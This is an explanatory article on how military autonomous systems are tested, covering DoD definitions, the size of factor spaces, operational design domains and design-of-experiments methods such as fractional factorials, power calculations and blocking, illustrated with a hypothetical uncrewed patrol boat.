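# Designed experiments, combination testing and scenario search for military autonomous systems

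## Military autonomy and the vocabulary of a test

A military autonomous system is a machine, usually an uncrewed vehicle, vessel or aircraft, that makes decisions in the field without waiting for a person to approve them. Before armed forces rely on such a machine, they test it by putting it in chosen conditions, letting it carry out a task and measuring the outcome. Weather, terrain, traffic, enemy action and the mission combine in far more ways than any test program can try, so testers pick a small share of the combinations and infer from the results how the machine would perform in the rest. Statisticians, software engineers and simulation specialists have each developed methods for picking these combinations. Most of the public record on the military use of these methods comes from the US Department of Defense.

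### What makes a system autonomous

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives the working definition for testers, under which an autonomous system has "the authority to make decisions independently without human intervention." Such systems typically carry no crew, but lacking a crew does not make a system autonomous. When a pilot flies a drone over a radio link, the aircraft has no authority of its own, and the pilot can respond if the picture on the screen looks wrong.

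The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the remotely piloted vehicle as an example of a system with a "human in the loop", meaning that the system needs a person's judgment to work. With a human "on the loop", the machine runs by itself while a supervisor watches and steps in if something goes wrong, like an operator who can shut down a fleet of warehouse robots. With the human "out of the loop", nobody supervises. One machine can move among these arrangements in a single trip. The guidebook's example is a driverless ground vehicle that navigates clear roads alone, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals a remote operator to steer it through the one-lane stretch, and then resumes on its own. Testers of that vehicle also have to test the handovers, including the case where it signals for help and no operator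 responds.

The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence (AI), though people often use the terms interchangeably. In its usage, autonomy means that somebody has delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying out the task. The driverless vehicle might recognize pedestrians by machine learning, in which software derives its behavior from example data, and plan its route by rules that programmers wrote. It could use no machine learning and still count as autonomous. The distinction affects what testers measure. They can measure an AI component's performance in isolation, such as the share of pedestrians it detects in a set of images. They must also test whether the whole vehicle delivers its cargo, because a vehicle with an excellent detector may still brake too late. Engineers test aircraft flight controls in a similar way, first as a subsystem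 and then in the air as part of the aircraft.

An autonomous system need not be a weapon. The Department of Defense uses the narrower term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A boat that only patrols and reports falls outside that category but still needs testing. The department's 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

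### What goes missing with the operator

The helmsman of a crewed patrol boat makes judgments that no test plan mentions, such as slowing down in fog or ignoring a radar contact where there is plainly open water. As the Department of Defense explains in its guidebook, the operator of a traditional system observes the conditions and adjusts the system to reach the objective safely. An autonomous system has to do both itself, so the test has to examine whether it can do so across varying conditions.

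The operator's absence causes problems before testing begins, when planners write the requirements that state what a system must do. Planners leave a great deal out of these because people can infer it. The guidebook describes systems engineers who try to specify that a robot arm avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They write that the arm shall not contact objects and that the arm shall grasp the tool. These rules contradict each other because the tool is an object, though a human worker would understand that the tool is an exception. If the engineers list the forbidden objects instead, the list will omit something that later appears in the workspace. Tests derived from such requirements will have the same contradictions and omissions.

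Removing the trained operator also affects safety, because the operator is an independent layer of protection and a "sanity check" on bad data. Without one, that responsibility moves to the designer, the developer and the tester. Highly trained operators still have accidents, in which the Department of Defense acknowledges losing millions of dollars of equipment and several lives every year. But software may fail in different conditions than people do, so long experience of how sailors get into trouble may be a poor guide to where a machine will.

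Operators also use equipment for jobs it wasn't designed to do. Engineers built the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous system has no crew to work out a new technique, so testers have to show that the system can do the new job. They would also have to show that a driverless vehicle designed for American roads can work in Britain if a commander wants to use it there.

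Testing an autonomous system takes more evidence than testing a crewed one. With a competent crew aboard, testers could try a modest number of conditions and trust the crew to cope with those in between, but they can't trust a new machine that way until tests give them reason to. The Department of Defense therefore requires operational testers to define the space of conditions in which the system will operate and to build a case for its performance across all of it. They must also collect data on how well the system perceives its surroundings, processes what it perceives and acts on the result. These stages depend on one another. If a boat's radar reports another vessel two seconds late, the software may compute a good maneuver around a position the vessel has already left, and testers could not tell from a record of the near miss alone which stage was at fault.

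### Who tests, and when

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks a system against its requirements while engineers are still building it. Operational testing puts the finished or nearly finished system in the hands of typical military users under realistic conditions, to learn whether it works for its mission.

During development, contractors test their own products and government teams run separate developmental tests. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this work, approves the test strategy for one class of the largest programs, and advises on others. The armed services conduct operational testing. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), each military department has an independent operational test agency that reports directly to the head of its service. Contractor staff may take part only to the extent that they would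 in real operations, for instance in maintenance. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the testers also keep a set of test data that the developers never see.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent Pentagon office commonly known as the testing office, oversees the service agencies. For programs on its oversight list, it approves the plan before any operational test begins, analyzes the data separately from the service's agency, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the testing office submits its report on the initial operational test.

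Suppose a navy is buying an uncrewed patrol boat that must avoid other vessels. In a developmental test, the contractor's engineers might send the same barge across the boat's bow twenty times in a sheltered bay and change the software between passes. In the operational test, sailors would launch the finished boat at night among fishing vessels while a team playing the enemy jams the boat's satellite receiver. The engineers can control conditions in the bay, so they have a good chance of explaining a failure. The operational test is more realistic, but the testers have little control over conditions such as fog.

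The Department of Defense encourages "integrated" events, in which a developmental test also gathers data for the operational evaluation. This saves money and reveals problems while they are still cheap to fix. But software can change after a test, so a boat that passed in March may be running different code by June. The instruction therefore calls for a review of whether later hardware or software changes have invalidated data that testers had already accepted.

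Those rules date from December 2024, and the testing office has since shrunk. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that workforce reductions meant weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls." In August, Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon had ended the public reports. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, and critics warn of costly mistakes. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived annual reports and oversight lists that it says are now far less accessible to the public. Outsiders can therefore check the office's earlier work much more easily than its current work.

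### The terms of a test

A *factor* is a condition that may affect performance and that the test varies or records. For the patrol boat, the factors are sea state (how rough the water is), visibility, traffic density and satellite navigation. The values that a factor takes in a test are its *levels*. Each of the boat's factors might have two levels: calm or rough sea, clear air or fog, light or heavy traffic, and working or jammed navigation. The *response* is what the testers measure, in this case the closest distance in meters between the boat and any other vessel. A *run* is one execution of the test at one setting of all the factors. For example, one run might be a single encounter in rough water, fog and light traffic with navigation working, with a response of 310 meters.

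Each of these requires a decision. A tester can switch a jammer on and off but cannot produce fog on demand, and must either wait for it or test in whatever weather occurs and record the conditions. Using only two levels of visibility leaves out thin mist. If the response records only whether the boat hit anything, a pass at 15 meters counts the same as one at 400 meters, even though only the closer pass is a concern.

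The *factor space* is the set of all possible combinations of factor settings. Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, which a test team could work through. But wave height and visibility vary continuously, and a real boat has many more than four factors, so its factor space is too large to test in full on any budget. The *operational envelope* is the part of the factor space in which the system is meant to perform. If the builder promises nothing in waves above 2.5 meters, a storm with higher waves is outside the envelope, though the boat may still encounter one.

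An *interaction* is a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose that four runs, all in calm water and light traffic, give these made-up closest distances:

| | Satellite navigation working | Satellite navigation jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 m | 360 m |
| Fog | 340 m | 90 m |

Fog reduces the boat's clearance by 60 meters when satellite navigation is working and by 270 meters when it is jammed. If the two factors did not interact, the 60 meters lost to fog and the 40 lost to jamming would add up, leaving 300 meters of clearance, but the actual figure is 90. A possible explanation is that fog and jamming together remove both of the software's sources for the boat's own position and speed, which it needs to predict where two vessels will pass. With jamming alone, the cameras can still supply these from landmarks, and with fog alone, the satellite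 signal can.

If the navy wants at least 200 meters, a tester who starts with clear weather and working navigation and changes one condition at a time sees three comfortable passes and gets no warning that the fourth combination falls short. Averages also hide the problem. Fog reduces the distance by 165 meters on average, but by a different amount in each column. In practice, though, four single runs would not establish the interaction. Waves and traffic differ between encounters, and a repeat of the worst run might give 190 meters instead of 90, so testers need more runs to tell an interaction from chance.

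Interactions can also involve three or more factors, as when the boat copes with fog and jamming together in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. There is reason to expect such interactions in autonomous systems, because the Department of Defense warns in its manual that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the rest of the system and on operating conditions.

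### Four ways to choose the runs

Testers have four main ways of choosing runs from a factor space, and Department of Defense policy or guidance includes all of them. The department cites design of experiments in its instruction, combinatorial testing in its 2024 manual, and surrogate models and automated boundary testing in its 2025 guidebook.

Design of experiments is the statistical discipline of choosing runs so that analysts can estimate, with known uncertainty, how much factors such as fog matter. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any two factors appears at least once, or of any three or more if the testers choose. Running the full list ensures that the boat has met every such combination. A space-filling design spreads runs evenly through a continuous factor space, usually in simulation, so that analysts can fit a fast approximation, called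 a surrogate model, and see how closest distance varies across all the conditions. Adaptive search chooses each new run based on the results so far, in order to find where performance changes abruptly, such as the thickness of fog at which a boat that had been passing at 300 meters starts passing at 90.

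## How many conditions an autonomous system can meet

With four factors at two levels each, the patrol boat has 16 combinations of conditions. Every further two-level factor doubles that number, and real lists contain far more than four factors. The size of the factor space depends on which conditions testers include when they analyze the mission on paper.

### From a mission to a list of factors

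Testers start by breaking the mission into tasks. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense advises them to continue until they understand "what, where, when, with whom, and how" the system must perform. The patrol boat has to leave harbor, cross to its patrol area, search it, follow suspicious vessels and come home. Each task has its own conditions. Mooring lines matter only in the harbor, and the speed of a suspicious vessel matters only while the boat is following it.

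For each task, the testers then list everything that might change the outcome. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reports that carmakers commonly draw this list as a tree. "Weather" might branch into precipitation and visibility, and precipitation into none, rain and snow. A test case takes one end point from each branch. According to the paper, highly complex environments need more general descriptions than trees. Snow, for example, depends on temperature, which may sit on a different branch.

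The factors also need a sensible level of detail. "Good or bad weather" is too coarse to explain a failure, but nobody can control something as fine as the size of fog droplets at sea.

Next, the testers choose levels and decide how to handle each factor. They control the factors they can set and record those they can only observe. For the task of avoiding other vessels in open water, an illustrative list might look like this:

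| Factor | Levels | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | calm, moderate, rough | record |
| Visibility | clear, mist, fog | record |
| Current | slack, along the course, across it | record |
| Light | day, twilight, night | control |
| Sun glare | none, ahead, to the side | control |
| Vessels nearby | one, a few, many | control |
| Type of nearest vessel | kayak, fishing boat, freighter | control |
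| Its approach | head-on, crossing, overtaking | control |
| Satellite navigation | working, intermittent, jammed | control |
| Radio link to supervisor | good, delayed, lost | control |

Ten factors at three levels give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings, but some cannot occur. There is no sun glare at night or in twilight, so only five of the nine pairings of light and glare exist, and removing the other four leaves 32,805 settings. Testers must remove only settings that are physically impossible. A freighter that sails at night without lights and broadcasts a false position is breaking the law, but a smuggler might do both, so that combination should stay in the test.

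By ignoring conditions that are not on the list, such as the colors of other vessels' hulls, testers assume that these conditions make no important difference. Suppose the boat's cameras cannot pick out a white hull in fog. Testers who had not recorded hull colors would see a safe pass and a near miss under seemingly identical conditions, and would probably attribute the difference to chance.

### Billions to trillions of combinations

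A test team running four encounters a day, every day of the year, would need about 40 years to run each of the 59,049 settings once. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory observe that test ranges can run only "a very limited number of live tests".

The Department of Defense gives a much longer list of factors in its guidebook. Weather factors include temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain factors include vegetation, obstacles, and surface hardness and color, while clutter factors include pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders and radio traffic. Threats may add a "myriad" more. There may be no friendly forces or many, with different roles and communication needs. The department concludes that the possible conditions and scenarios "could easily be in the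 range of billions to trillions of combinations."

The department gives no calculation for this estimate, but a rough check is simple. The weather, terrain and clutter lists have about 25 entries. At three levels each, these give 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, combinations, and five more three-level factors for threats and teammates bring the total to about 206 trillion. Many of the entries are related, as cloud is to illumination, so fewer combinations can actually occur, but the department's range still looks reasonable.

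Even simulation can run every combination of conditions only when there are few factors. Twenty factors at four levels each give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, settings, and a computer that simulated one per second would take about 35,000 years to finish. A million computers would take 13 days, and the department does envisage high-performance computing that examines trillions of scenarios. But ten more factors at four levels would multiply the work by about a million, and the million computers would then take more than 35,000 years. Some decision software also runs properly only in real time, so a ten-minute encounter takes ten minutes to simulate. At that speed, the million computers would take 21 years to cover the original 20 factors.

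Besides the number of runs, testers must consider which conditions the runs cover and how realistic they are. The department distinguishes test quantity, meaning enough test points to characterize the system, from test quality, meaning that each point is realistic enough to believe. Twenty passes by the same barge in the same bay show how much the boat's behavior varies under those conditions, but not how it behaves in fog. Quantity and quality compete for resources, because methods that examine very large numbers of conditions rely on simplifying assumptions that make each result less accurate, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover many conditions.

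Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that execute during a test, does not measure how many input conditions have been tested. The boat's software might execute every line during one clear afternoon, because the same lines process images of clear air and of fog. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2022) is therefore developing ways to measure how much of the space of input conditions a set of tests covers, based on the combinations the tests include.

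Testing can still be feasible when a system faces a huge number of possible conditions. Engineers don't test a bridge under every combination of wind, load and temperature, because physics allows them to calculate what happens between the cases they have measured. Testers would interpolate in a similar way if they saw the boat pass at 340 meters in moderate waves and at 320 in rough ones, and assumed that it would pass at about 330 in between. According to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, comprehensive testing of a system with a large factor space is feasible only when testers can describe its performance well enough to interpolate. The office adds that this is difficult for machine learning, which has no underlying theory to support interpolation and often responds chaotically to small changes in input.

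Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that advises the Pentagon, were more pessimistic. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, they argued that the space of possible conditions is too complex and nonlinear for design of experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. They also rejected random sampling, because testers are unlikely to know how often each condition will arise. They made an exception for systems with few inputs, such as anti-lock brakes and hands-free parking, which engineers can test by traditional means.

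Seven years later, the department recommended design of experiments for autonomous systems in its guidebook. The two positions are compatible, since an experiment can show which conditions matter most without ruling out failures between the conditions tested. Counting combinations cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about how smoothly these systems respond to changing conditions.

### Continuous factors, sequences and unlisted conditions

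The calculations so far treat each condition as a short list of levels that stay fixed during a run. But visibility is continuous, and "clear", "mist" and "fog" are points that the testers picked. Suppose they run the boat at visibilities of 10 kilometers, 2 kilometers and 100 meters, and it passes every time. At 100 meters its cameras detect nothing, so the software relies on radar. At 400 meters the cameras might detect blurred shapes and give wrong distances, and the software might give their data more weight than the radar's. The boat would then fail at a visibility between two levels where it had passed.

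The order of events matters too. If jamming starts after the boat has tracked a barge for a minute, the software already has a good estimate of the barge's course, but if jamming starts first, the software may never get one. A table of factors and levels would list both runs as a barge with navigation jammed. Five events can happen in 5! = 120 orders and ten events in 3,628,800, and the intervals between them can also vary.

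Order has this effect because the software retains information, so two boats in identical water may behave differently because of what each encountered an hour earlier. Sparrow and colleagues therefore include the contents of the machine's memory in their description of the space, along with its current inputs, mission context and available actions.

Other vehicles add more factors. If another vessel can have any of three bearings, three headings and three speeds, it has 27 possible states. Three vessels of different types have 27³ = 19,683 combinations of states, and five have about 14 million. A fishing boat may also turn because the patrol boat turned, so testers cannot fix its path in advance without making the encounter less realistic. Sparrow and colleagues expect the number of possible conditions to grow even faster when a person and a machine share perceiving, reasoning and choosing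 actions.

Testers cannot know how many factors their list omits. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a ground vehicle that continues to learn after delivery. It gets stuck on fallen branches, and its software adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The color of the ground now affects where the vehicle will go, but testers who planned their runs before the incident would have had little reason to vary it. Simulation is a poor way to discover such factors because it contains only what its programmers put in. Live tests at sea or on rough ground include conditions that nobody thought to specify, so even a few such tests are valuable.

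### Ways to shrink the space

Testers cannot run every combination, so they look for ways to reduce the number. One way is screening, in which they vary many factors in a small early experiment and drop those that appear to have little effect. If they start with 20 four-level factors and keep eight, 65,536 combinations remain, and a computer that simulates one per second can run them all in about 18 hours.

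Screening may miss an interaction. Testers who screened only in clear weather, where jamming reduced the boat's clearance by just 40 meters, might drop jamming from the list and never see the 90-meter pass in fog. Screening results also go out of date when the software changes.

The department recommends a related technique that discards conditions instead of whole factors. Testers run many cheap simulations, set aside the conditions in which the system is sure to fail or succeeds easily, and run expensive tests only in the rest. If those tests contradict the simulations, the testers correct the model and run the simulations again. This catches errors only in the conditions the testers kept. Suppose the simulated radar works perfectly in heavy rain but the real one does not. The simulated boat passes easily, so the testers set heavy rain aside and miss the error because they never test the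 real boat in it. A few live runs in the discarded conditions would offer some protection.

Grouping levels is simpler. Merging four levels into two for each of 20 factors reduces 1.1 trillion settings to about one million, which would take 12 days to simulate at one run per second. But a merged level can hide differences that matter. "Poor visibility" might include both fog and heavy rain. Both obscure a camera's view, but rain interferes with radar much more than fog does. If all the poor-visibility runs used fog, a good result would be little evidence that the system works in rain.

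Testing components separately eliminates even more settings. Suppose that ten of the 20 factors affect only how well the boat detects other vessels and the other ten affect only how it steers around them. Testing the two functions separately takes 4¹⁰ + 4¹⁰ settings, or about 2.1 million, instead of 1.1 trillion. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) sets out a similar approach for aircraft, in which designers assign each subsystem the part of the aircraft's operating conditions in which it has to work.

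The saving depends on the components being as independent as the testers assume. Suppose a camera system detects a buoy 95 percent of the time and loses it for half a second every ten seconds. That may be acceptable for a detector, but if the steering software treats each reappearance as a new object, the boat will swerve every ten seconds. The Department of Defense warns that subsystems that perform well separately may be ineffective together, and that even tests of the assembled system may not reveal everything that emerges in real operations. It therefore advises testing single components first, then groups of components, then the whole platform. Tests on a smaller, cheaper vehicle may also miss interactions that occur in the full system.

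Finally, the armed forces can restrict what the system may do. The department describes "task-based certification", which is similar to the graded qualifications people earn in training. A boat might first qualify to patrol one stretch of coast by day in calm weather and then, after further tests, at night. If the restrictions hold ten of the 20 factors at a single level, about one million settings remain. Unlike the other methods, this one does not rely on someone's judgement that some permitted conditions are too unimportant to test. But it works only if the boat stays within its limits, and weather can change halfway through a patrol.

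### Civilian limits and military envelopes

Makers of self-driving cars rely heavily on such restrictions. They call the permitted conditions the "operational design domain". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, following an existing standard, defines this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can cover weather, location and time of day. The standards body ASAM argues in its *OpenODD Concept Paper* that developers have to define this domain before they can establish what a vehicle can and cannot do. Civilian standards for describing the domain include Britain's PAS 1883 from 2020 and the international ISO 34503 from 2023, both cited in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024).

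The domain corresponds roughly to a military system's operational envelope, but the two differ in who sets the limits. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) treats the domain as part of the product's design. It states in its 2020 guidance that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's complete domain through testing, so the manufacturer has to describe it. A carmaker can exclude snow and sell its cars only where it seldom snows, but a navy has much less freedom to exclude conditions because it has to patrol where it is needed. Military testers therefore need both the contractor's account of where the boat should work and their own account of where the mission will take it. Places where the two accounts differ are obvious candidates for testing.

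Leaving the permitted conditions is also more dangerous in war. A driverless taxi that meets unexpected snow can often pull over and wait, but an enemy with a jammer can easily disable a patrol boat that stops whenever it loses satellite navigation. An opponent who learns the limits of a military system can deliberately create conditions just beyond them.

The mission can change as well. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and was designed for a low-intensity conflict. A later war might require it to fly where the enemy blocks satellite signals. Commanders could then send the aircraft on missions it cannot perform, or ground it when it could have performed them. Tests limited to the conditions it was designed for would do little to help them decide.

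Some researchers nevertheless want to adapt the civilian approach. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a paper on software that helps commanders plan and coordinate operations, suggests that testers could specify a bounded envelope for each system, tied to a role such as advising or planning, and draw test scenarios from it, as the car industry does. But the paper describes command and control as "uniquely adversarial" and leaves it to future work to adapt civilian methods to generate hostile scenarios automatically.

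Under its 2024 manual, the Department of Defense expects test plans to account for realistic conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions outside those bounds. If the patrol boat's envelope ends at waves of 2.5 meters, the test team has reason to try it in 3-meter waves too, in simulation if a live test is too dangerous, to see whether it turns back, alerts its supervisor or carries on with the patrol.

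## Live tests planned as statistical experiments

Every live run of the patrol boat needs range time, other vessels to meet it, a safety crew and suitable weather, so a program may get only a few dozen runs. Design of experiments is a method for choosing those runs so that each one adds information about every factor. Statisticians developed it for farm trials a century ago, and manufacturers and armed forces later adopted it.

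### What the older practices miss

Testers have often changed one factor at a time from a baseline, which hides interactions such as the one between fog and jamming. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), a collection of training material and case studies from the Pentagon's testing office, includes a 16-shot example for an air-to-ground missile. Averaged over the other factors, its miss distances are:

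| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

When a test starts at short range and lower airspeed, changing either factor alone slightly reduces the miss distance. Only shots at both long range and high airspeed show that changing both makes it about four times as large.

Another common practice is to run a few realistic scenarios picked by experienced people. These scenarios usually differ in several ways at once, so a bad result has several possible causes. The Navy's Remote Minehunting System, an uncrewed vehicle, could deploy its sonar or keep it reeled in against the hull. According to DOT&E, analysts who reviewed the early tests found lower detection rates but could not tell whether the sonar's position, the test location or something else was responsible.

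A different mix of scenarios can also look like a change in the system. A Virginia-class submarine seemed to detect fewer mines in a follow-up test than in its original one because the second minefield contained a different mix of mine types. The sonar had not become significantly worse.

Repeating each condition many times avoids some of these problems but soon exhausts the budget. In 1996 the Navy tested a shipboard radar against simulated targets. Six target, environment and radar factors gave 96 combinations, and repeating each one 30 times would have taken 2,880 runs and 96 hours. The testers completed 670. According to *Radar Detection Performance Using Design of Experiments*, a case study from the Air Force's graduate school, they chose the runs by informal criteria and could analyze the results only as pass or fail.

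### A 16-run experiment

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. For the patrol boat's four two-level factors it has 16 runs. Each row below describes two of them, which differ only in whether satellite navigation is working:

| Sea state (A) | Visibility (B) | Traffic (C) | Navigation (D), first half | Navigation (D), second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | clear | light | working | jammed |
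| rough | clear | light | jammed | working |
| calm | fog | light | jammed | working |
| rough | fog | light | working | jammed |
| calm | clear | heavy | jammed | working |
| rough | clear | heavy | working | jammed |
| calm | fog | heavy | working | jammed |
| rough | fog | heavy | jammed | working |

This example assumes for now that the testers can produce fog and waves on demand. The effect of a factor is the mean response at its high level minus the mean at its low level. For fog, the testers take the mean closest distance in the eight foggy runs and subtract the mean in the eight clear runs. Half of the runs in each group have rough water, half have heavy traffic and half have jamming, so the average effects of those factors cancel. The testers can calculate the effect of each other factor, such as traffic, by regrouping the same 16 results by that factor.

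Repeats of the same encounter give different distances. If σ is the standard deviation of this scatter, the mean of eight runs has a variance of σ²/8, and the difference between two such means has a variance of σ²/4. The standard error of this difference, or the typical size of the error in the estimated effect, is σ/2. For a total of N runs divided equally between two levels, it is 2σ/√N, or 0.71σ for eight runs in total. If the boat's distances have a standard deviation of 60 meters, the standard error is 30 meters with 16 total runs and 42 meters with eight.

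Testers who changed one factor at a time would need 40 runs to match the precision of the 16-run factorial, with eight at the baseline and eight after each of the four changes. They would still learn nothing about interactions. In the factorial, the interaction between fog and jamming is half the difference between fog's effect with navigation jammed and its effect with navigation working. In the earlier made-up figures, fog reduced the boat's clearance by 270 meters with navigation jammed and by 60 meters with it working, so the interaction is −105 meters. Its standard error is also σ/2, so it is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

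Some military testers worried that spreading runs over many conditions would leave too few in each. DOT&E responds with an example of 12 runs, three in each of four conditions. Fitting one statistical model to all 12 gave error bars 25 to 50 percent narrower than analyzing each group of three separately. This gain depends on the results having about the same scatter in every condition. If a boat behaved consistently in clear air but erratically in fog, the model's error bars for fog would be too narrow.

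The 16 runs also include no repeats from which to measure σ. Analysts usually assume that interactions among three or four factors are negligible and estimate σ from the variation that would otherwise be attributed to them. If the boat fails only when fog, jamming and heavy traffic occur together, this approach counts part of the failure as noise.

### Half the runs

If the navy can make only eight runs, the testers could run just the first half of the table. If calm, clear, light and working are coded as −1 and the other levels as +1, then D = ABC in those eight runs, meaning that the navigation setting always equals the product of the other three. This is a half fraction, the simplest kind of fractional factorial design. Each factor still has four runs at each level.

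The drawback is *aliasing*, in which two effects produce the same pattern in the data, so that no analysis can separate them. Because D = ABC, the design confuses these pairs of interactions:

| Interaction | Confused with |
|---|---|
| Sea state and visibility (AB) | Traffic and navigation (CD) |
| Sea state and traffic (AC) | Visibility and navigation (BD) |
| Sea state and navigation (AD) | Visibility and traffic (BC) |

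The testers can estimate only the sum of the two interactions in each pair. If they find −105 meters for the second pair, fog and jamming may be making each other worse, or waves and traffic may be. If the two interactions were −105 and +105, the estimate would be zero and the testers would notice neither. Each factor's own effect is also aliased with a three-factor interaction, which testers usually expect to be small. Running the other eight combinations would let them estimate all these effects separately.

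Testing only a fraction of the combinations saves more runs as the number of factors grows. For an upgraded F-15 radar that had to pick out moving ground vehicles, planners listed seven two-level factors, including the target's speed and size, which give 128 combinations. They planned 32 initial runs and up to 20 more. Silvestrini, Parker and Sammito (2012), in *Design of experiments for information technology systems*, recommend fractions for early testing, when the aim is to find out which factors matter. Their own example, a hypothetical test of software that exchanges messages, runs all 72 combinations four times, for 288 runs. That many runs may be practical for testing message software but is unlikely to be for encounters at sea.

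### Confidence and power

Testers can report an effect that does not exist or miss a real one. Confidence is the probability of not reporting an effect when there is none, so 95 percent confidence (also called 5 percent significance) allows one false alarm in every 20 tests where no effect exists. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size.

Suppose jamming really does change the closest distance by 60 meters, which equals σ. With 16 runs the standard error is 30 meters, and at 5 percent significance the testers report an effect only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 59 meters, from zero. Estimates scattered around a true value of 60 exceed 59 only about half of the time, so the power is 52 percent. The same calculation for other cases gives:

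| Runs | Power for an effect of σ (60 m) | Power for an effect of 2σ (120 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29% | 81% |
| 16 | 52% | 98% |
| 32 | 81% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the testers know σ. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, power is lower. A 32-run design that analysts later drew up for the Navy radar had 78 percent power to detect an effect of size σ.

Many of the military examples settle for 80 percent confidence, which would raise the 52 percent figure to 76 percent. But the boat's factorial estimates ten effects (four main effects and six two-factor interactions), and at that confidence level testers would expect to report two of them even if none existed.

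A single power figure for a whole test can also mislead. A test plan for the minehunter used 112 mine targets and had 93 percent power to detect a ten-point shortfall in its overall detection rate, but only 56 percent power to detect a ten-point difference in detection rate between seabed and moored mines.

Testers also have to decide, before the data come in, whether to assume that a system meets its requirement. If they assume that it falls short until the results show otherwise, a small test is hard to pass, so the program manager has a reason to pay for more runs. If they assume that it meets the requirement, a small test is easy to pass, and DOT&E points out that the manager then has a motive to cut the testing budget.

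### Why pass/fail results are expensive

Suppose the boat keeps at least 200 meters away in 80 percent of encounters with navigation working and in 60 percent with it jammed. If testers record only whether each run passed, the difference between the two observed rates has a variance of (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n, or 0.4/n, where n is the number of runs at each setting. For 80 percent power at 5 percent significance, the true difference of 0.2 must be about 2.8 standard errors. That takes about 80 runs per setting, or 160 in all, which is ten times as many as the full factorial.

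If testers record the distance in meters and it follows a bell curve, those pass rates correspond to averages 0.59 standard deviations apart, a difference that takes about 45 runs per setting to detect. The reduction in runs is larger for systems that seldom fail. Distinguishing a 99 percent success rate from 95 percent takes about 280 runs per setting with pass/fail results, but only about 34 with distances. The smaller number assumes that the bell curve fits the rare close passes as well as the typical ones, and 34 runs are too few to confirm that.

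DOT&E gives similar figures for a hypothetical chemical detector. Testers would need 224 trials to detect a ten-point change in the probability of an alarm if they recorded only whether the alarm sounded, but 80 if they recorded how long it took to sound.

Some runs may end without a measurement, as when an aircraft runs out of time before finding its target. Analysts can record the detection time as "more than six hours", for example, instead of counting the run as a failure, and fit a curve of detection times to all the runs. In one example with ten runs, three of which ended without a detection, this raised the confidence from 82 to 93 percent that the aircraft would find its target more than half of the time. The gain depends on choosing a curve of the right shape.

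### What a range can control

Testers can usually choose the order of the runs, and standard designs assume that they randomize it. Conditions drift during a test as the tide turns, salt builds up on the camera lenses and the crews of the other vessels get more practice. If all the jammed runs came last, the testers could mistake the effects of this drift for effects of jamming.

Testers can account for differences between days by dividing the runs into *blocks*, groups that share the same uncontrolled conditions. Running the first half of the boat's table on Monday and the second half on Tuesday gives each day an equal number of runs at every level and at every pair of levels. Any constant difference between the days then cancels out of all the main effects and two-factor interactions. The testers can measure that difference but not identify its cause, because the weather, the crew and the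 state of the boat may all have changed overnight.

Fog is harder to test because testers cannot alternate between fog and clear air from run to run, as they can with jamming and traffic levels. Suppose they complete the factorial over four days, one for each combination of sea state and visibility, with four runs a day. They then estimate the effect of fog by comparing two days with two other days. If daily averages have a standard deviation of 40 meters for unrelated reasons, the standard error for fog is √(40² + 30²), or 50 meters, while for traffic and jamming it is still 30. More runs on the same four days would reduce only the 30-meter term, so getting the standard error for fog below 40 meters would require more days.

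Statisticians handle such hard-to-change factors with *split-plot* designs, which account for how often each factor changes. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments* tells test planners to note any use of these designs or of blocking. A test of a new aircraft jammer shows how much the frequency of changes can affect statistical power. The testers had eight sorties with up to eight engagements each and could not easily change the aircraft or the threat between engagements. For an effect of σ, the design had 98 percent power for jamming but only 26 percent for aircraft type.

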